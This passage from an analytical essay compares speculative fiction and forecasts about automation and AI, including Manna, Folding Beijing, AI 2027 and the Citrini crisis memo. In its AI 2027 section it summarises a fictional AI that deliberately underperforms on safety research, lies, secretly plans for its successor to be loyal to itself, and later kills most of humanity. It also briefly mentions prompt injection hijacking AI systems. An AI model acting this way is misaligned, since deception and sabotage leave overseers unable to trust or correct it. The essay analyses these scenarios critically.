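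Stross doubts that anyone would want an AI with a mind like a person's. Customers want a machine that does a job, and a conscious one might get bored, argue or have a right not to be switched off. He therefore expects AI that treats its user's needs as its own. CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reprints his claim that such a system is no more likely to raise its own intelligence than "your right hand is likely to grow a motorcycle". Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quotes his forecast of "increasingly solicitous machines defining our environment".

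Stross's forecast describes today's AI assistants very well. But his argument doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, because a system doesn't have to want to improve itself. AI companies already tell their systems to help build the next ones, and the systems do it because it is their job. Stross was right about what customers would buy, but he overlooked that the companies would want this help for themselves. A machine also doesn't need a humanlike self to do harm. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face this summer, and nobody has to suppose that they had such a self to explain it.

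He grants that uploading isn't obviously impossible, but he predicts that it would cause a religious conflict fiercer than the one over abortion, because it would challenge the belief in an immortal soul. Such opposition may slow a technology less than he supposes. The Catholic Church has condemned in vitro fertilisation for decades, yet more than ten million children have been born through it.

Biology is a bigger obstacle to uploading. The researchers in *Accelerando* start with the lobster's stomatogastric ganglion, a real cluster of about 30 neurons that controls its stomach. Biologists have known the ganglion's wiring for decades, but they can't predict its behavior from the wiring alone, because the strengths of the connections vary from one animal to another and change with the chemicals around them. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which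 has about 140,000 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Stross's doubts about uploading are therefore still reasonable, but machines could design better machines without uploading.

Nick Bostrom's simulation argument holds that if advanced civilisations run many detailed simulations of their ancestors, then most people who seem to be living in the early twenty-first century are inside one. Stross objects that nobody could prove or disprove this. That is still true, short of a message from whoever is running the simulation, but it has little bearing on what AI will do next. In the novel, Pamela makes the argument. She is over eighty and refuses the treatments that would make her young. She tells her grandson that death will be like "waking up as someone bigger", and that if she is wrong she will just be a silly old fool.

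## Manna and Folding Beijing: where people go when their work is not needed

People who can't take part in the economy of *Accelerando* can move to Saturn. On Earth, a society that no longer needs most people's work has to put them somewhere. In Marshall Brain's *Manna* (2003), they go to windowless dormitories. In Hao Jingfang's "Folding Beijing" (2012), which Ken Liu translated into English in 2015, they work for part of the night and sleep through the next forty hours.

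### From the headset to the dormitory

Brain's *Manna* begins with a PC at the back of a burger restaurant in North Carolina. It runs a program called Manna, which uses sales figures from the cash registers to predict when the bins will fill up, and talks the staff through every job by headset. When it tells an employee to put out the wet-floor cone, she does so and says "OK", and it gives her the next step. Jacob, the 15-year-old narrator, finds that this makes the job easier, but his father tells him he is "nothing but a piece of a robot".

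Warehouses had been directing workers to the right shelf by headset since the 1990s. Brain's *Manna* extends the method to every task and removes the manager. In the story, the Burger-G chain dismisses more than 3,000 managers and assistant managers, which saves nearly $100 million a year. It gains another $150 million from better staffing and faster work. With about 1,000 restaurants and some 50 workers at each, the chain could have used this money to pay every worker another $5,000 a year, but the founder gives himself a raise instead.

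Each new version of the program does more. Version 3.0 fires people. When a friend of Jacob's is late for the third time, it gives him ordinary instructions for half an hour and then sends him to the back of the store, where a guard is waiting with dismissal papers. Version 4.0 tells a worker that he took 4 minutes 10 seconds over a task for which the industry average is 3 minutes 30. The employers' systems also exchange records, so nobody will hire anyone that one of them has marked as slow or unreliable.

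Employers' sharing of records harms workers the most. Employers normally have to treat good workers fairly well because those workers might leave, but in *Manna* every other employer uses the same software and has plenty of unemployed people to choose from. Everyone with a headset therefore earns the minimum wage, even though people still do all the work, and do it nearly twice as well. It is a little odd that no rival restaurant offers the best workers slightly more.

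About a decade later, a chip company starts selling a vision processor for $8,000, and robots replace the workers. Manna already has every job broken down into steps, so it gives the instructions to robots instead. Brain assumed that robots lacked only sight, and that good robotic hands were easy to make. Computers have been good at recognising objects for about a decade, but people still clean restaurant toilets, partly because hands turned out to be harder to build than he thought.

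Jacob becomes a school administrator and keeps his job longer than most. When he loses it, Manna detects that he can't pay next month's rent and that nobody has offered to take him in, so two robots walk him straight from the dismissal interview to a bus. The government used to send unemployed people welfare cheques but found it cheaper to house and feed them directly. It puts them in brown cubes, 417 feet on each side, made of a baked clay foam called terrafoam. Each cube holds 76,800 people in rooms five feet by ten, and bunk beds are doubling that number.

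The food is acceptable and the robots are polite. If Jacob walks too far from the building, they tell him to turn back because of construction work or a rabid dog. If he keeps going, they inject him and he wakes up in his room. Americans still hold elections, but only candidates with rich supporters get on the ballot, and cameras and microphones make it impossible to organise a protest.

### Manna and the OECD survey

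Software that does some or all of a manager's work is called algorithmic management. The fullest international survey of it is *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. More than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries took part, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary by TUAC, the OECD's trade union advisory committee. New Stardom's *How Algorithms Are Quietly Taking Charge of Everyday Work* reports that 90 per cent of firms in the United States and 79 per cent in the four European countries surveyed used such tools, compared with about 40 per cent in Japan.

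The OECD asked about fifteen uses of the software, and Manna clearly has nine. It sets schedules and targets, assigns tasks and gives instructions. It also checks whether people have finished, how long and how fast they work, and where they are, and it punishes poor work. The OECD's list also includes rewarding good work, which Manna never does.

The 90 per cent includes many firms that are nothing like Burger-G, since a café that uses a program to draw up its weekly rota counts as much as a warehouse that times every movement. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces* found that tools for evaluating workers, which come closest to Manna's later versions, were very common only in the United States. The survey questioned managers, not the people working under the software. Most managers thought it improved their decisions, but some worried that nobody was clearly accountable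 for the results.

Some American firms have come close to version 3.0. In 2019 The Verge obtained documents in which Amazon's lawyers described a warehouse system that tracked each worker's productivity and automatically generated warnings and dismissals. Amazon said that supervisors could override it. A 2024 EU directive requires a human to make any decision to dismiss delivery riders and others who work through online platforms. The OECD's list doesn't include employers sharing their records of individual workers, and without such sharing a dismissed worker can still start again elsewhere.

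### A thousand credits a week

In the second half of *Manna*, two women arrive in Jacob's room and tell him that he can leave. His father had bought him two shares in a company called 4GC, and each share entitles one person to live in the Australia Project. Its founder, Eric Renson, sold a billion shares at $1,000 each. He spent $250 billion on 1.5 million square miles of the Australian outback and about $600 billion on mines, factories and anything else a billion people need to support themselves. The rest of Australia later joined. Nobody can use more than one share, so Jacob gives his second to his roommate, Burt.

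Every member gets 1,000 credits a week without having to work. An outfit costs 6 credits, and housing costs between 100 and 500 a week. Jacob's guide, Linda, says that everything is free because the members already own the land, the energy and the robots. The credits are used to ration limited resources, such as each day's electricity. Members can also pool their credits, as millions did to build space elevators. People keep what they order until they die, and then the robots recycle it, so nobody inherits a fortune.

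The land comes to about two acres each, much of it desert. It is harder to believe that anyone could live on a $1,000 stake, which would earn $30 a year at 3 per cent. Brain solves this with robots that build more robots, so that a small stake can grow until it supports everyone. The shareholders also had to buy before they needed the shares. Jacob's father, an airline pilot, had $2,000 to spare, but most people in terrafoam presumably had no parent who could buy them shares, and they stay there.

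The Project has not had a murder in years, and its safety depends on an implant called Vertebrane. Surgeons replace three vertebrae in the neck with a computer and route the spinal cord and the main sensory nerves through it. The computer can supply sights and sounds directly to the brain, block pain and move the body. It also records everything a person senses and does, and robot referees watch the recordings as they come in. If someone runs at another person with a raised bat, a referee disconnects the attacker's brain from his muscles, takes over his body and detains him for retraining.

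Linda assures Jacob that, unlike with Manna, the user is always in control, but the referees can override him. They can stop him through the implant in his neck, whereas the terrafoam robots need a needle. Linda says that the members make the rules together, which is a real difference from America. But if the referees stopped following those rules, the members would be physically unable to resist. Jacob agrees to the operation on his third day, before his lessons on voting, punishment and the referees.

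He does ask what would stop someone from taking over the system and turning everyone into zombies. Linda replies that Vertebrane doesn't run programs, but learns, judges what it has learned as a conscious person would, and would reject an instruction to do harm. Experience with present AI systems suggests this is poor protection. They also interpret what they read instead of simply executing it, yet attackers can sometimes hijack them by hiding instructions in a web page or an email.

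The economic plan doesn't require the referees or total surveillance, which Brain included because he thought anonymity leads to abuse. A society could divide the machines' output equally without putting implants in its members' spines, though it would probably have some crime, as every society does.

Brain's account of how the two men use their freedom is more persuasive. Jacob goes to a village modelled on colonial Williamsburg, where he grows his own food and makes clay pots. Burt spends nearly all his time in virtual worlds while Vertebrane feeds, washes and exercises his body. Burt needs a small space, simple food and something to watch, roughly what he had in terrafoam, but he chose this life and can leave it when he likes.

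### Three populations on one piece of ground

Hao, who studied physics and then took a doctorate in economics and management, sets *Folding Beijing*, published in Uncanny Magazine, in a city that three populations take turns using. The buildings fold into solid blocks, the ground turns over, and another set opens on the other side. First Space has one side to itself for 24 hours. Second Space has the other side by day and Third Space has it by night. While one population uses the city, the others lie in "cocoon-beds" that keep them asleep with gas.

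| | First Space | Second Space | Third Space |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 million | 25 million | 50 million |
| Hours out of every 48 | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Time in the city during an 80-year life | 40 years | 26 years 8 months | 13 years 4 months |
| Hours of city time for each million people | 4.8 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

The last row accounts for crowding. If the two sides of the ground are equally large, a person in First Space has thirty times as much use of the land as a person in Third Space. If the city instead divided its 80 million people into three equal shifts of about 27 million, everyone would have 16 hours, the same as Second Space has now.

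Lao Dao, the hero, is 48 and has spent his whole life in Third Space, so he has been awake for about eight years. He sorts rubbish for five of his eight waking hours. He is raising a little girl, Tangtang, and wants to send her to a kindergarten that teaches music. A month's fees are nearly twice his monthly wage of 10,000 yuan. If he skipped his morning meal for a year, he could save 36,000 yuan, enough for two months' fees. To earn more, he illegally carries a love letter from a student in Second Space to Yi Yan, a woman in First Space, who turns out to be married.

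Lao Dao is one of 20 million waste workers who pick recyclable material off conveyor belts by hand. The city could easily use machines instead. In Second Space, a moving floor takes the rubbish from people's doors, and in First Space robots wait at tables and cars drive themselves. Yi Yan's husband, Wu Wen, offers a senior official a way to automate the waste processing. The official refuses because tens of millions of people would lose their jobs.

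Lao Ge, who was born in Third Space and now handles logistics for the government, explains the policy to Lao Dao:

1. As wages rise and machines get cheaper, firms replace people. Output grows, and so does unemployment. The factories and farms outside Beijing already have hardly any workers.
2. If the government protects workers or gives them better benefits, labour becomes more expensive and firms hire even fewer people.
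3. European governments shortened everyone's working hours to share out the jobs, but he thinks that this drained the economy of energy.
4. It is better to shorten the time for which some people live, and to keep them busy during it. The government therefore moved them into the night.
5. People at the bottom also barely notice inflation. Those who can get loans spend the new money, and the price of basic necessities doesn't rise.

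The fourth step applies Europe's policy only to the poor, and to their whole lives instead of their working day. Twenty million people working five hours each do 100 million hours of sorting in every 48. If they were awake for both days and worked eight hours on each, 6.25 million of them could do it all. The other 13.75 million would be out of work, and Beijing hides this unemployment by putting people to sleep.

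Lao Ge's second step is plausible if employers pay for the protection, for example through a tax on wages. It is weaker if the government funds benefits with a tax on profits or land, because such a tax doesn't make workers more expensive to hire. He doesn't mention that possibility, perhaps because the people who would pay the tax live in First Space.

### Who owns the machines, and who gets any money

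Boing Boing's *Folding Beijing* (2016) described Hao's story as one about "the obsolescence of labor and the preservation of privilege", which also fits *Manna*. Brain blames concentrated ownership. Linda tells Jacob that if a few people own all the resources, everyone else is at their mercy, and she proposes that everybody own an equal share. Hao says little about who owns Beijing's machines and asks instead how money can still reach people when a machine could do their work for less.

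Money reaches people in Third Space through waste work. The waste workers together earn about 200 billion yuan a month, and the other 30 million residents live largely by selling them noodles, clothes and insurance. If the official had approved Wu Wen's machines, they would have put the waste workers out of work, and the noodle sellers would soon have lost their customers. Very little other money comes in. Lao Dao has never seen a 10,000-yuan note, a month's pay for him, until Yi Yan takes ten of them out of her purse.

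Terrafoam residents have no money. Each has about 50 square feet, or half that with bunk beds, compared with about 65 for Lao Dao's neighbour Peng Li. They eat three meals a day, while Lao Dao goes hungry because he would rather spend the money on Tangtang, a choice nobody in terrafoam can make. Even a small income lets people act on what they care about, which is a good reason to give them cash instead of meals.

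Hao's official has a problem only because wages are Third Space's sole source of income. If its residents owned a share of Wu Wen's machines, they could welcome the automation, since they would receive part of the savings and no longer have to handle rotting food. But they would still be asleep for 40 of every 48 hours, and their shares would not give them more of the ground or a vote on the timetable.

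### Shared ownership

Equal shares would have to be large to replace wages. In 2025 the total wealth of American households, including their homes, came to roughly $500,000 a person. If this wealth were divided equally and earned 4 per cent a year, each person would have $20,000 a year to live on. The richest tenth of households own nearly nine-tenths of household-owned stock, and the poorer half own about 1 per cent. AI may make capital far more productive, and smaller stakes would then be enough, but people without any stake would gain nothing.

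Renson bought his resources on the open market. Sam Altman suggested a more practical method in his essay *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021). He proposed taxing large companies 2.5 per cent of their value each year, payable in shares, and distributing the proceeds to every adult citizen. If people kept all the shares, they would own about a fifth of each company after ten years.

People given equal shares might not keep them. In 1992 the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed money immediately and sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a few years a small number of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. Brain avoids this by allowing each person to use only one share and by recycling possessions at death. His rules are strict, but equal ownership can't last without something like them.

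Even without hasty sales, people's holdings would become unequal. Suppose two families start with the same amount and earn 10 per cent a year. One reinvests everything, and the other spends half its earnings. After fifty years the first family is ten times as rich as the second. Today wages limit the effect, because most people who save little can still work. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that full automation would remove that limit, and that the largest and most patient investors would end up with almost everything. They therefore favour steep taxes on capital, preferably in many countries at once, since owners can move it abroad. If they are right, handing out shares once would only delay the problem, and a country would have to keep redistributing capital.

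### Basic income

A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no requirement to work. The philosopher Karl Widerquist reads *Manna* as a case for one. Jacob's 1,000 credits work much like a basic income, but he receives them as an owner. The government in Brain's America had also paid people an income, through welfare cheques, and stopped when it found something cheaper. The recipients couldn't prevent this because they had no work to withhold and no real vote.

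The same thing could happen to Musk's "universal high income". Alaska shows what recipients can do while they can still vote. Since 1982 the state has paid almost every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. In 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half to help balance the budget. Alaskans could not stop him, but the dividend became a leading issue in the next election for governor, and the winner had promised to restore it in full.

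A government would also have to fund a basic income. Many rich countries raise most of their revenue from taxes on wages, and that revenue would shrink as wages fell. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood propose relying on consumption taxes at first. If AI systems later used a growing share of resources, people's spending would become too small a part of the economy to rely on for revenue, and governments would have to tax the AI systems. A basic income, like shared ownership, therefore needs a claim on the machines' output, so the two differ less than they seem to.

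A cheque equal to his wage would clearly improve Lao Dao's life by giving him five more hours with Tangtang every time he woke up. But it wouldn't get her into a good kindergarten, because there are too few places and richer parents buy most of them before the queue forms. If every family received another 10,000 yuan a month, the fees would probably rise until the same children got in. The city would have to open more kindergartens, which it could staff by letting some of the millions of people it keeps asleep stay awake to work.

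### Preserved jobs

Beijing has chosen the third remedy, which succeeds better than the public works in *Player Piano*, where the men can see that they aren't needed. When Lao Dao's father became a waste worker, his family celebrated for three days. The job had strict entry requirements, and the rubbish does need sorting. Lao Dao doesn't despise his work, but his pride depends partly on not knowing that a machine could replace him.

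People can benefit from such jobs without being deceived. In 2020 the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl began offering a paid job to every long-term unemployed resident. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who studied the programme, found that it improved participants' incomes, sense of security, social contact and feeling of common purpose. The participants knew that the jobs existed for their benefit. But they could turn the jobs down, and the organisers tried to fit the work to each person and to the town's needs.

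The programme was small, and nobody had kept a machine out of use to make room for it. The main fault of the waste stations is that the city does keep machines out of use, so millions of people do unpleasant work that no one has to do. The city could buy Wu Wen's machines, go on paying the sorters and offer them something better to do, such as looking after children. Wages would cost the government no more than they do now, and sorting would cost less if the machines are as good as Wu Wen says. First Space would still have to let the sorters out in the daytime, when the children are awake.

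## AI 2027 and The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis: fiction written as forecast

In Marshall Brain's *Manna*, software first tells a restaurant's staff what to do on 17 May, and no reader would fault Brain because nothing happened that day. Daniel Kokotajlo and his four co-authors asked for *AI 2027* to be judged more strictly. They filled a story about the next few years with dates and figures, invited people to check it, and later graded it themselves.

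Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In a rougher 2021 forecast in the same form, he had anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. He wrote the sequel, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (April 2025), with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the text livelier and announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

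They wrote the first few months, worked out what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026 they mainly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that they had much less to go on, because in the story AI starts to speed up AI research and the old trends no longer hold.

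### From Agent-1 to Agent-4

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI mainly to do AI research. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, steals one of OpenBrain's models and stays a few months behind.

| Model | Date in the story | Speed of progress in algorithms | What OpenBrain's researchers do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Early 2026 | 1.5 times normal | Manage it closely, like a scatterbrained employee |
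| Agent-2 | January 2027 | 3 times | Each manage a team of AIs |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | 4 times, and 10 times by June | Stop coding; the best still help to choose experiments |
| Agent-4 | September 2027 | 50 times | Barely follow what is going on |

A speed of 1.5 means the company learns as much in a week as it would have in a week and a half without AI. In March 2027 it runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. They make research only four times as fast, because they have to wait for experiments to run on a limited number of chips. Good's intelligence explosion had no such delay. By June the researchers wake each morning to another week's worth of progress, and when they suggest an idea, they often learn that the AIs tested it three weeks earlier.

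Agent-4 has the wrong aims because of how OpenBrain trained it. The training rewarded success and honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions OpenBrain couldn't tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 therefore regards its rules much as a chief executive regards red tape, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to its workings makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been doing the work badly on purpose. Someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story branches on that decision.

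In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins over the government by giving excellent advice and quietly trading favours. AI 2027 puts people's last plausible chance of control in December 2027, when the public is in high spirits. Most job losses come after that, and the government looks after the unemployed so well that they don't mind. The American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace that is really a deal between themselves. In 2029 "humans realize that they are obsolete". Managers go through the motions, and others live on a luxurious basic income. In 2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

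In the slowdown ending, researchers isolate several copies of Agent-4, ask them all the same questions and catch them telling contradictory lies. They shut it down and build Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Humans stay in control, but according to AI Futures Project, that control belongs to a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials. Everyone else is alive but has very little say. AI Futures Project doesn't recommend this outcome either. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Larsen wanted an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade.

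In *R.U.R.* and *Player Piano*, people lose their work first and their political power afterwards. *AI 2027* reverses the order. Researchers lose their intellectual importance, then everybody loses political control while most people still have jobs. If that is right, mass unemployment would come too late to serve as a warning. The reversal depends on OpenBrain keeping its best models to itself for months. Real companies did this less in 2025 than *AI 2027* predicted. By October 2026 the gap between internal and released models may have been widening, since OpenAI had an unreleased model that could write hundreds of mathematics papers.

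### The authors mark their own work

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the story's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The story's rapid takeoff starts in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, 21 months of progress takes 32 months, so the takeoff would start in December 2027 and end around mid-2029. They then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

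The 65 per cent averages very different results. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the story. Its value reached $500 billion in October instead of June. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5. That comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because OpenAI later audited the problems its models kept failing and found that about 80 of the test's 500 would reject correct answers. Even a perfect programmer could have struggled to reach 85.

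Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the results by category because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which they thought would count for too much if every prediction had equal weight. A simple average would have been 75 per cent. The lowest results were for predictions about how much AI speeds up research. AI Futures Project says it lowered its estimate of the early-2025 speed-up because of a trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which came out after *AI 2027*. One of the graders noted in a reply on Second Thoughts that revenue has moved further ahead of the story since the grading.

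This is more than most forecasters do, and a score of 65 per cent is respectable. However, 2025 was easy to predict by extending existing trends, as AI 2027 did, and the events that matter most depend on those trends accelerating sharply in 2027. So far, AI companies' feedback loops are too weak to sustain themselves, and good predictions about revenue don't indicate when that will change.

### The curve that reaches infinity

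The most detailed criticism of the 2027 date came in June 2025 from a physicist who writes under the name titotal. METR had found that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, had been doubling every few months. Part of AI 2027's timeline model extended this trend, and in one version each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, all the doublings together take 50 months. In a little over four years, then, the AI can handle tasks of infinite length, and the date is the same whether it starts with tasks of one hour or one second. Titotal objected that a forecast so insensitive to what AI can do now depends very little on the data, and also noticed that the forecasters had published a curve their model did not produce.

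Lifland accepted the criticism of the curve and some of the others. The authors revised the model in July 2025, which pushed their median date back by a year and a half, and replaced the faulty graph in December. The error also affects the grading. The length of tasks that AI can complete grew at 66 per cent of the predicted pace when measured against the original graph, but at 104 per cent when measured against a curve the model actually generates.

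AI 2027 had a fair defence of its accelerating curve. People can work on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no upper limit on the length of project it could complete. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so if such an AI is possible, the doublings have to speed up at some stage. But this doesn't establish that they have started to speed up, or that they do so by 10 per cent each time, and Titotal was right that the 10 per cent was a guess.

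The title of AI 2027 has also misled people. When the authors published the scenario, 2027 was their single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

### The memo from June 2028

Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on Sunday 22 February 2026. It consists mainly of a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028, complete with invented Bloomberg headlines about real companies. Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), as the memo itself is called, opens with the statement that it is "a scenario, not a prediction". The idea came from Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. The chain of events goes like this:

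1. AI gets good enough at coding for companies to build software they used to buy. Software firms have to cut their prices, and then their staff.
2. Other companies replace office workers too, and spend part of the savings on more AI.
3. The people they dismiss take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year now drives for Uber and makes $45,000, and so many others do the same that drivers' pay falls.
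4. Office workers used to do most of the country's optional spending. They cut back, and so do colleagues who fear they will be next.
5. Companies sell less, so they replace more people with AI to protect their profits.
6. Software companies that investors had bought with borrowed money can't repay their loans, many of which belong to life insurers.
7. Reliable borrowers in San Francisco and Seattle start to miss mortgage payments, because their lenders had assumed that a good salary would last for thirty years.

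By the date of the memo, unemployment is 10.2 per cent and the S&P 500, the main index of American shares, has fallen by 38 per cent. Output has grown, but Citrini points out that machines spend nothing on themselves, and it calls much of the output "Ghost GDP", meaning production that appears in the national accounts without passing through households.

In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, companies no longer need people as workers but still need them as customers, so replacing workers causes a crash. In *Accelerando*, companies trade with one another and can do without human customers. People are better off in Citrini's version in one respect, because businesses and governments lose money when households are poor and so have a reason to help them.

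### What the shares did

On the Monday after publication, the S&P 500 fell by about 1 per cent. Several companies Citrini had named, including American Express and DoorDash, fell much further. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

The falls had other causes too. President Trump had just announced new tariffs, and Brady (2026) reports that European shares fell on the Tuesday as the tariffs took effect at 10 per cent. Investors had also been selling shares for a year because of worries about AI. IBM had one of the worst falls on the Monday, about 13 per cent, because Anthropic had announced that its AI could modernise the old programs that many of IBM's customers run.

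A tariff affects most of the market, so it doesn't explain why a payment card company did several times worse than average. The memo probably contributed to the fall in the share prices of the companies it named. But a fall after publication isn't evidence that the story is true, or even that investors believed it. An investor who thought it was nonsense could still have sold on Monday morning if they expected others to take it seriously.

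### Where the money goes

Economists mostly objected to the fourth and fifth steps. Fortune (2026) made the general point that Citrini assumes the lost wages disappear from the economy for good. In the memo's own example, that money goes to other people. A company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its employees lose $30 million, of which AI suppliers gain $15 million and the company's owners gain the rest, unless competition forces the company to pass it on to customers through lower prices.

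Total demand falls only if these people spend less than the employees did. They may well spend less, since the rich save a larger share of their income. Suppose the employees would have spent $27 million of the $30 million and the new recipients spend $15 million. That leaves a gap of $12 million. If someone borrows the savings to build a data centre, the money goes to builders and chipmakers and the gap closes. In the memo, technology companies spend between $150 billion and $200 billion on data centres every quarter. The central bank can also encourage borrowing by cutting interest rates, and the government can send people cheques.

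Citrini also counts some gains as losses. It describes AI assistants that find cheaper insurance, avoid card fees and push an estate agent's commission down from 2.5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. On a $500,000 house, the lower commission saves the family at least $7,500 to spend on something else, but the memo mentions only what the agent loses.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) covers the best-known rebuttal, by Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities. Flight argued that businesses adopt new technology slowly at first, and that a rush to replace workers would drive up the price of computing until people were cheaper for many jobs. The second argument is Restrepo's point about scarce computing power, which holds only until companies build enough chips.

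Citrini already replies to these objections in the memo, arguing that low interest rates can't make a product manager worth $180,000 again if an AI does her work for $200 a month. That is true, but the central bank might still keep total spending up while millions of people stayed much poorer than before. Citrini is more convincing about who would lose from cheap intelligence than about a general collapse.

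### What happened to jobs in 2026

The best evidence for the start of the chain comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In August 2025 they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. In their August 2026 update, they put the gap at 19 per cent but reported no widespread displacement.

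AI may not have caused all of the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting. The economists allowed for this by comparing workers within the same company. This removes the effect of anything that hurt the whole company, but it doesn't remove the effect of a company hiring fewer beginners to save money.

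Wu studied recent graduates and found no clear effect of AI. Both results could be right. If a fifth of young graduates would normally go into the most exposed jobs, and there are 19 per cent fewer of those jobs for them, just under 4 per cent of all graduates are affected. Some of those find other work, so a study of graduates in general could easily miss the remaining effect.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, it is the wrong kind of job loss for Citrini's story. The crisis depends on experienced people with high salaries and large mortgages losing their jobs, because the top tenth of earners do more than half of consumer spending. A 23-year-old who can't get a first job in programming has a serious problem, but she had no high salary or large mortgage to begin with. Citrini also says that office workers do 75 per cent of optional spending, and that losing 2 per cent of their jobs would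 cut such spending by 3 to 4 per cent. If those 2 per cent were typical office workers and stopped all optional spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 per cent. The rest would have to come from unusually big spenders losing their jobs, or from people who still have jobs cutting back out of fear.

Readers will soon be able to check more of the memo. In it, American job openings fall below 5.5 million in the figures published in October 2026, while the S&P 500 comes close to 8,000.

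### Why detail persuades

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in US-Soviet relations. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

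Both *AI 2027* and the Citrini memo supply a reason for every step. A reader who finds each one plausible may feel that the whole story is plausible too, but the chances multiply. If a story has ten steps, each 80 per cent likely given no information about the others, and the steps are independent, all ten happen only 11 per cent of the time:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × … (ten times) ≈ 0.11

The steps in these stories aren't independent, because fast progress in AI would make most of them more likely. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, and each of ten steps has a 95 per cent chance of happening if progress is fast and a 65 per cent chance if it is slow. Each step is still 80 per cent likely overall, but the chance that all ten happen is about 31 per cent, which is well under half but higher than the 11 per cent it would be if the steps were independent. Multiplying the overall probabilities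 can therefore make a story seem less likely than it is, and a critic should first ask what the steps have in common.

Michael Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* (2026) is a memo with the same date and almost the same opening sentence as *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, except that unemployment is 3.1 per cent. It reads just as smoothly. At least one of the two memos is wrong, and readers can't tell which from their form or style.

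### What one path is good for

In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview about *AI 2027*, Lifland admits that vague claims are more likely to be true, but says it is still useful to work through one specific course of events, even an unlikely one. Military planners do the same when they play out a war over Taiwan.

Writing the steps down exposes mistakes that a general statement would hide. "AI will transform research" is almost impossible to refute. But AI 2027 says that 200,000 copies of Agent-3 make research four times as fast, so it has to explain why the figure isn't a thousand, and anybody who thinks it is two can dispute the estimate. Titotal could find the fault in the curve only because AI 2027 had published it. Citrini gave figures for one company's budget, so readers can trace where the money goes and see that it doesn't vanish.

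*AI 2027* was also meant to get critics to make predictions of their own. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a sceptic who thinks its forecasts are "way off", predicts that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" at the end of that year. This prediction would be easier to test if the sceptic had defined "meaningfully", since AI systems already write much of the code for their successors.

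This defence covers only the parts of a story that somebody can check in time. A reader commenting under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* points out that the authors can check predictions about revenue and test scores, but nobody can check whether a model is aligned (has the aims its makers intended) until something goes badly wrong. Agent-4's secret disloyalty matters more to the plot than any of the figures, and it is the hardest part to test. If a model behaved well in every test, the company could not tell from those tests whether it was loyal or hiding its disloyalty.

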